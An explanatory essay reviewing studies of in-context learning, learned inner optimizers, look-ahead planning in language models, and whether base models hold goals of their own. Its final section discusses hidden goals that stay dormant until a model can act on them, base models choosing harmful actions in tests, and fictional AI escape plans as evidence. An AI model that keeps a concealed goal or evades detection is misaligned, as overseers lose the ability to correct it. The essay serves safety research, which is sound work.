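On regression problems, a researcher can calculate what the perfect predictor would answer. If the answers contain no noise, it fits the examples exactly, which is ordinary least squares. If they do contain noise, it should trust the examples less and keep *w* closer to zero. With one input, and with noise and true values of *w* that both follow bell curves, the best choice is

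$$w \;=\; \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of *w*. This method is called ridge regression. The candidates give quite different answers on the same two examples.

| Method | *w* | Prediction for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.5 | 6 |
| Two gradient steps | 2.25 | 9 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Least squares | 3 | 12 |

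In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained ordinary Transformers on problems with eight inputs and compared their predictions with those of these methods. On noiseless data, the predictions of one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. On noisy data, a large network's predictions followed ridge regression with the best value of λ. Adding layers therefore brought the networks closer to perfect prediction and changed which algorithm best described them.

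A network whose predictions match least squares could be using many gradient steps or a direct formula, since both can give the same answer. In a 16-layer network, small neural-network probes recovered the sum of each input times its answer at around the 7th layer, and the least-squares weights from around the 12th. Both methods need that sum, so the finding is consistent with either.

### Next-token training on sequences

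These networks were trained only on regression problems, so they had been taught to learn from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a fixed linear function of the one before, and the function changed from sequence to sequence. Given 16, 8, 4, for example, a predictor has to work out that each number is half the last.

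The networks learned to do this in two stages. The first layer paired each item with the one before it, as in (16, 8) and (8, 4), and later layers fitted a model to the pairs. As the sequence got longer, the prediction error of a seven-layer Transformer fell almost exactly as it would for seven steps of an optimization method the researchers had derived beforehand. In networks with only linear attention, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter formula and lose almost no accuracy.

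The researchers call this learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Its objective is to reduce the prediction error on the sequence so far, which is nearly the objective the developers trained the whole network on. On new prompts, however, the two objectives no longer matched. When the researchers gave the network a regression task as a sequence of example inputs and answers, it improved with more examples but did worse than it could have, because it paired each answer with the next input, which was unrelated.

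Written as a sequence, the earlier example is 1, 3, 2, 6. Pairing every neighbour gives (1, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 6), and a least-squares fit to these pairs gives *w* = (3 + 6 + 12)/(1 + 9 + 4) = 1.5 instead of 3. The network optimizes the wrong objective because pairing neighbours was right for every sequence in its training data. The coverage step fails here for an inner optimizer, although this one is small and harmless.

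### Pretrained language models

None of this shows that a model trained on web text learns by gradient descent when it reads a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea on LLaMa-7B, a base model. They either put one to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news articles by topic, in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples.

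Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions, whereas fine-tuning on the average error over a batch gives the same result in any order. Prompting was also more sensitive to order than fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time. The model's ten most likely next tokens overlapped much less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42 per cent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent.

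Shen and colleagues also argue that the hand-built parameters are implausible for a real model. More than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMa's matrices are far less sparse. Another matrix depends on the number of examples, which isn't known in advance.

This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that in-context learning trains a small model inside the activations. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the relevant parameters of single layers, which didn't match the model's behaviour either, but they couldn't test every possible subset. Sensitivity to the order of examples doesn't rule out gradient descent, because a network that reads from left to right can only use earlier examples to update each one, and several layers of gradient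 descent under that restriction can also depend on order.

### Recognizing a task or learning one

A model may sometimes use examples only to recognize a task it already knows. Three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" show a model that the task is to classify sentiment, but teach it little about what praise sounds like. This would help explain why LLaMa performed better with eight examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on eight examples.

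Training can favour either memorization or a general method. Suppose a network trains on tosses of four coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It could memorize the four coins and use each prompt to work out which one it has, or learn a general method for estimating any coin's bias. After three heads in four tosses, memorizing gives heads a probability of 0.64 and the general method gives 0.67. After 95 heads in 100 tosses, memorizing can't go above 0.8, while the general method gives 0.94. Memorizing is the perfect predictor for these four coins, but with thousands of coins it takes far more capacity than the general method and predicts only slightly better.

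In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe in-context learning as a trade-off in which a network's preference for a solution depends on both the solution's loss and its complexity. They model the network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, with weights that change during training. As Shen and colleagues note, Raventós and colleagues had found that the algorithm a network learns changes as its training tasks become more diverse.

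Testing whether a model can learn a new task, rather than recognize one it already knows, requires tasks that the training data can't have taught. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, using Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, represented 0 and 1 by randomly chosen DNA letters, and gave the model up to 128 examples of a rule before a new string to transform. One rule flips every bit and then sets the first four to zero, so that 01011100 becomes 00000011.

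Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40 per cent of the time, and the best of the Qwen3 language models, given digits instead of DNA letters, was right about 35 per cent of the time. Guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples. The comparison between the two families may favour Evo2, because long runs of a few repeated symbols look like DNA and very little like web text. Results for individual rules rest on only eight trials each.

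Evo2 learned new rules in context even though its training data contained no lessons, quizzes or translated word lists, so in-context learning doesn't depend on human writing that sets out examples for a reader. Breslow and colleagues say their results don't distinguish gradient descent from other mechanisms.

### Preparing for later tokens

Planning is a different ability from fitting a rule to examples, and some apparent evidence of planning has a simpler explanation. If a probe can read the token after next from a model's current activations, the model may have chosen that token in advance, or the information that helps it predict the next token may also help predict the one after. For instance, a model that has recognized a recipe can expect both "tablespoons" now and "sugar" two words later.

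In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one token because it will be useful at a later one. They tested for pre-caching with myopic training, which blocks the part of the training signal that rewards work at one token for helping at a later one. Their experiments on language models mostly favoured breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

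Rofin and colleagues, who had used the same distinction to explain Othello-GPT's board, devised a task that is impossible without pre-caching. Each text begins with random letters and continues with whichever letter most often followed an A. In "B A C D A C A B", an A is followed by C twice and B once, so the continuation is C. Recording which letters follow an A doesn't help the network predict the random letters, but it needs that record later to predict the continuation. Two-layer networks with myopic training never learned the task.

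Predicting ordinary text also seems to require some pre-caching. Small networks with myopic training had an average loss of 3.29 on simple children's stories, compared with 2.53 for networks trained normally. If these losses are in nats, as is usual, the difference is about 1.1 bits per token. Probes for grammar worked about equally well on both kinds of network, but pre-caching mattered more for tracking how far into a story a passage came.

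In a larger model, the roughly 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured the ratio of its effect on predictions of later tokens to its effect on the prediction of the next one. Features with a very high or very low ratio often concerned code or formal structure. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features that mattered most to later predictions contributed less to this map. They conclude that this kind of look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

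### Chess moves and rhymes

Two other studies used interventions and found something closer to planning. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a move from a single evaluation of the board when the program's separate search is switched off. They found that the network represents moves further along the best line of play, and that altering those representations affects its choice of the current move. However, Leela trains on games against itself rather than on text, and it learns to match the moves that an explicit search preferred. Its training therefore rewards the results of search much more directly than training on web text does.

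The evidence in language models comes from the Anthropic study that also traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it selected a final word for the second line in advance and wrote the line to end with that word. Features for possible final words became active before it had written any of the line. Suppressing one of those features made the model end the line with a different word, and activating the feature for an unrelated word made it write a line that led up to that word.

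This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rofin and colleagues' result, which averages over ordinary text in a much smaller model. Couplets are a tiny fraction of web text and unusual because the last word of the line constrains all the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so the study can't show how much of the planning came from pretraining. Representing one or two candidate words in advance is far more limited than comparing many possible continuations and choosing the one that scores best.

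### A path that next-token training misses

Some text can only be predicted by working backwards from its end. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built such a task from a star-shaped map, in which several roads lead out from a central town. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring towns in random order, then names the centre and a destination at the end of one road, and the network has to write out the route.

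Only the first town on the route is hard to predict, because the network must trace the links back from the destination to the centre to choose it. Every later town follows from the one before, because each town on a road has only one onward link. A network that looks up each next link but guesses which of the five roads to take has a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on the first town and almost no loss on the rest. A perfect predictor has no loss on the first town, so here perfect prediction requires something like planning.

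The trained networks learned the lookup but chose the first town no better than chance, even on maps like those in their training data. During training, the network is always given the correct earlier towns when it predicts a later one, so it has to find the route itself only at the first step. That step is hard to learn gradually, because tracing half of the road back doesn't help in choosing the town. Training the network to predict several towns at once, without showing it the ones in between, solved the problem. Detkov and Thomson's networks similarly learned rules only when the training data left out the intermediate states.

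The network does not come close to perfect prediction here, even though the text has zero entropy, and a network of the same size could have done better with a different training method. The result also weakens the argument that a network trained to predict the products of planning must learn to plan, because it can learn everything else about a route without learning how to choose it.

### Goals in base models

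An inner optimizer with a goal of its own would favour some outcome across many different prompts, even where that made its predictions worse. None of the studies described so far found this in a base model. The procedure in von Oswald and colleagues' networks minimizes prediction error within one sequence, and the small model it trains disappears when the sequence ends. Claude planned its rhyme in order to write the poem a user had asked for.

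In the most direct test so far, Marks and colleagues used a coin flip in which one result led to a pleasant task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference for that result, but the base model typically did not. This is evidence against one particular preference in one base model. Tice and colleagues found that base models often chose harmful actions, but those choices depended heavily on the text about AI in their training data, as we would expect if the models were playing a character.

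Janus gives a general reason to expect no such goal: pretraining never rewards a model for steering events. Pre-caching doesn't change this, because training rewards the model for preparing for later text, not for influencing it. But training doesn't remove a goal that has no effect on the model's predictions, so both the mesa-optimization argument and Christiano's malign-prior argument allow for processes that predict well until they have an opportunity to act on their goals.

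Finding no sign of a goal in ordinary testing is weak evidence that a model has none, because such testing covers few prompts. If researchers try 3,000 prompts chosen at random and see no sign of a goal, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it appears on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000. A goal that depends on a rare situation might never appear in the sample.

Goal-directed text is also ambiguous evidence about whether a predictor has goals. If a base model writes a speech in which an AI plans to escape its developers, the plan may belong only to the character. But a researcher who explains all such text this way could never detect a goal in the predictor. It is just as easy to mistake a character's goals for the model's, since a model trained on novels will write schemers whether or not it has goals of its own.

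Looking inside the network helps only if researchers know what to look for. Von Oswald and colleagues could write down the exact quantities their proposed optimizer should compute, then train probes to find them. Nobody has a similar formula for an unknown goal in a model trained on web text. Even for a known algorithm, Shen and colleagues couldn't search all the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model. The most capable base models, where a goal would matter most, are mostly unavailable to outside researchers.
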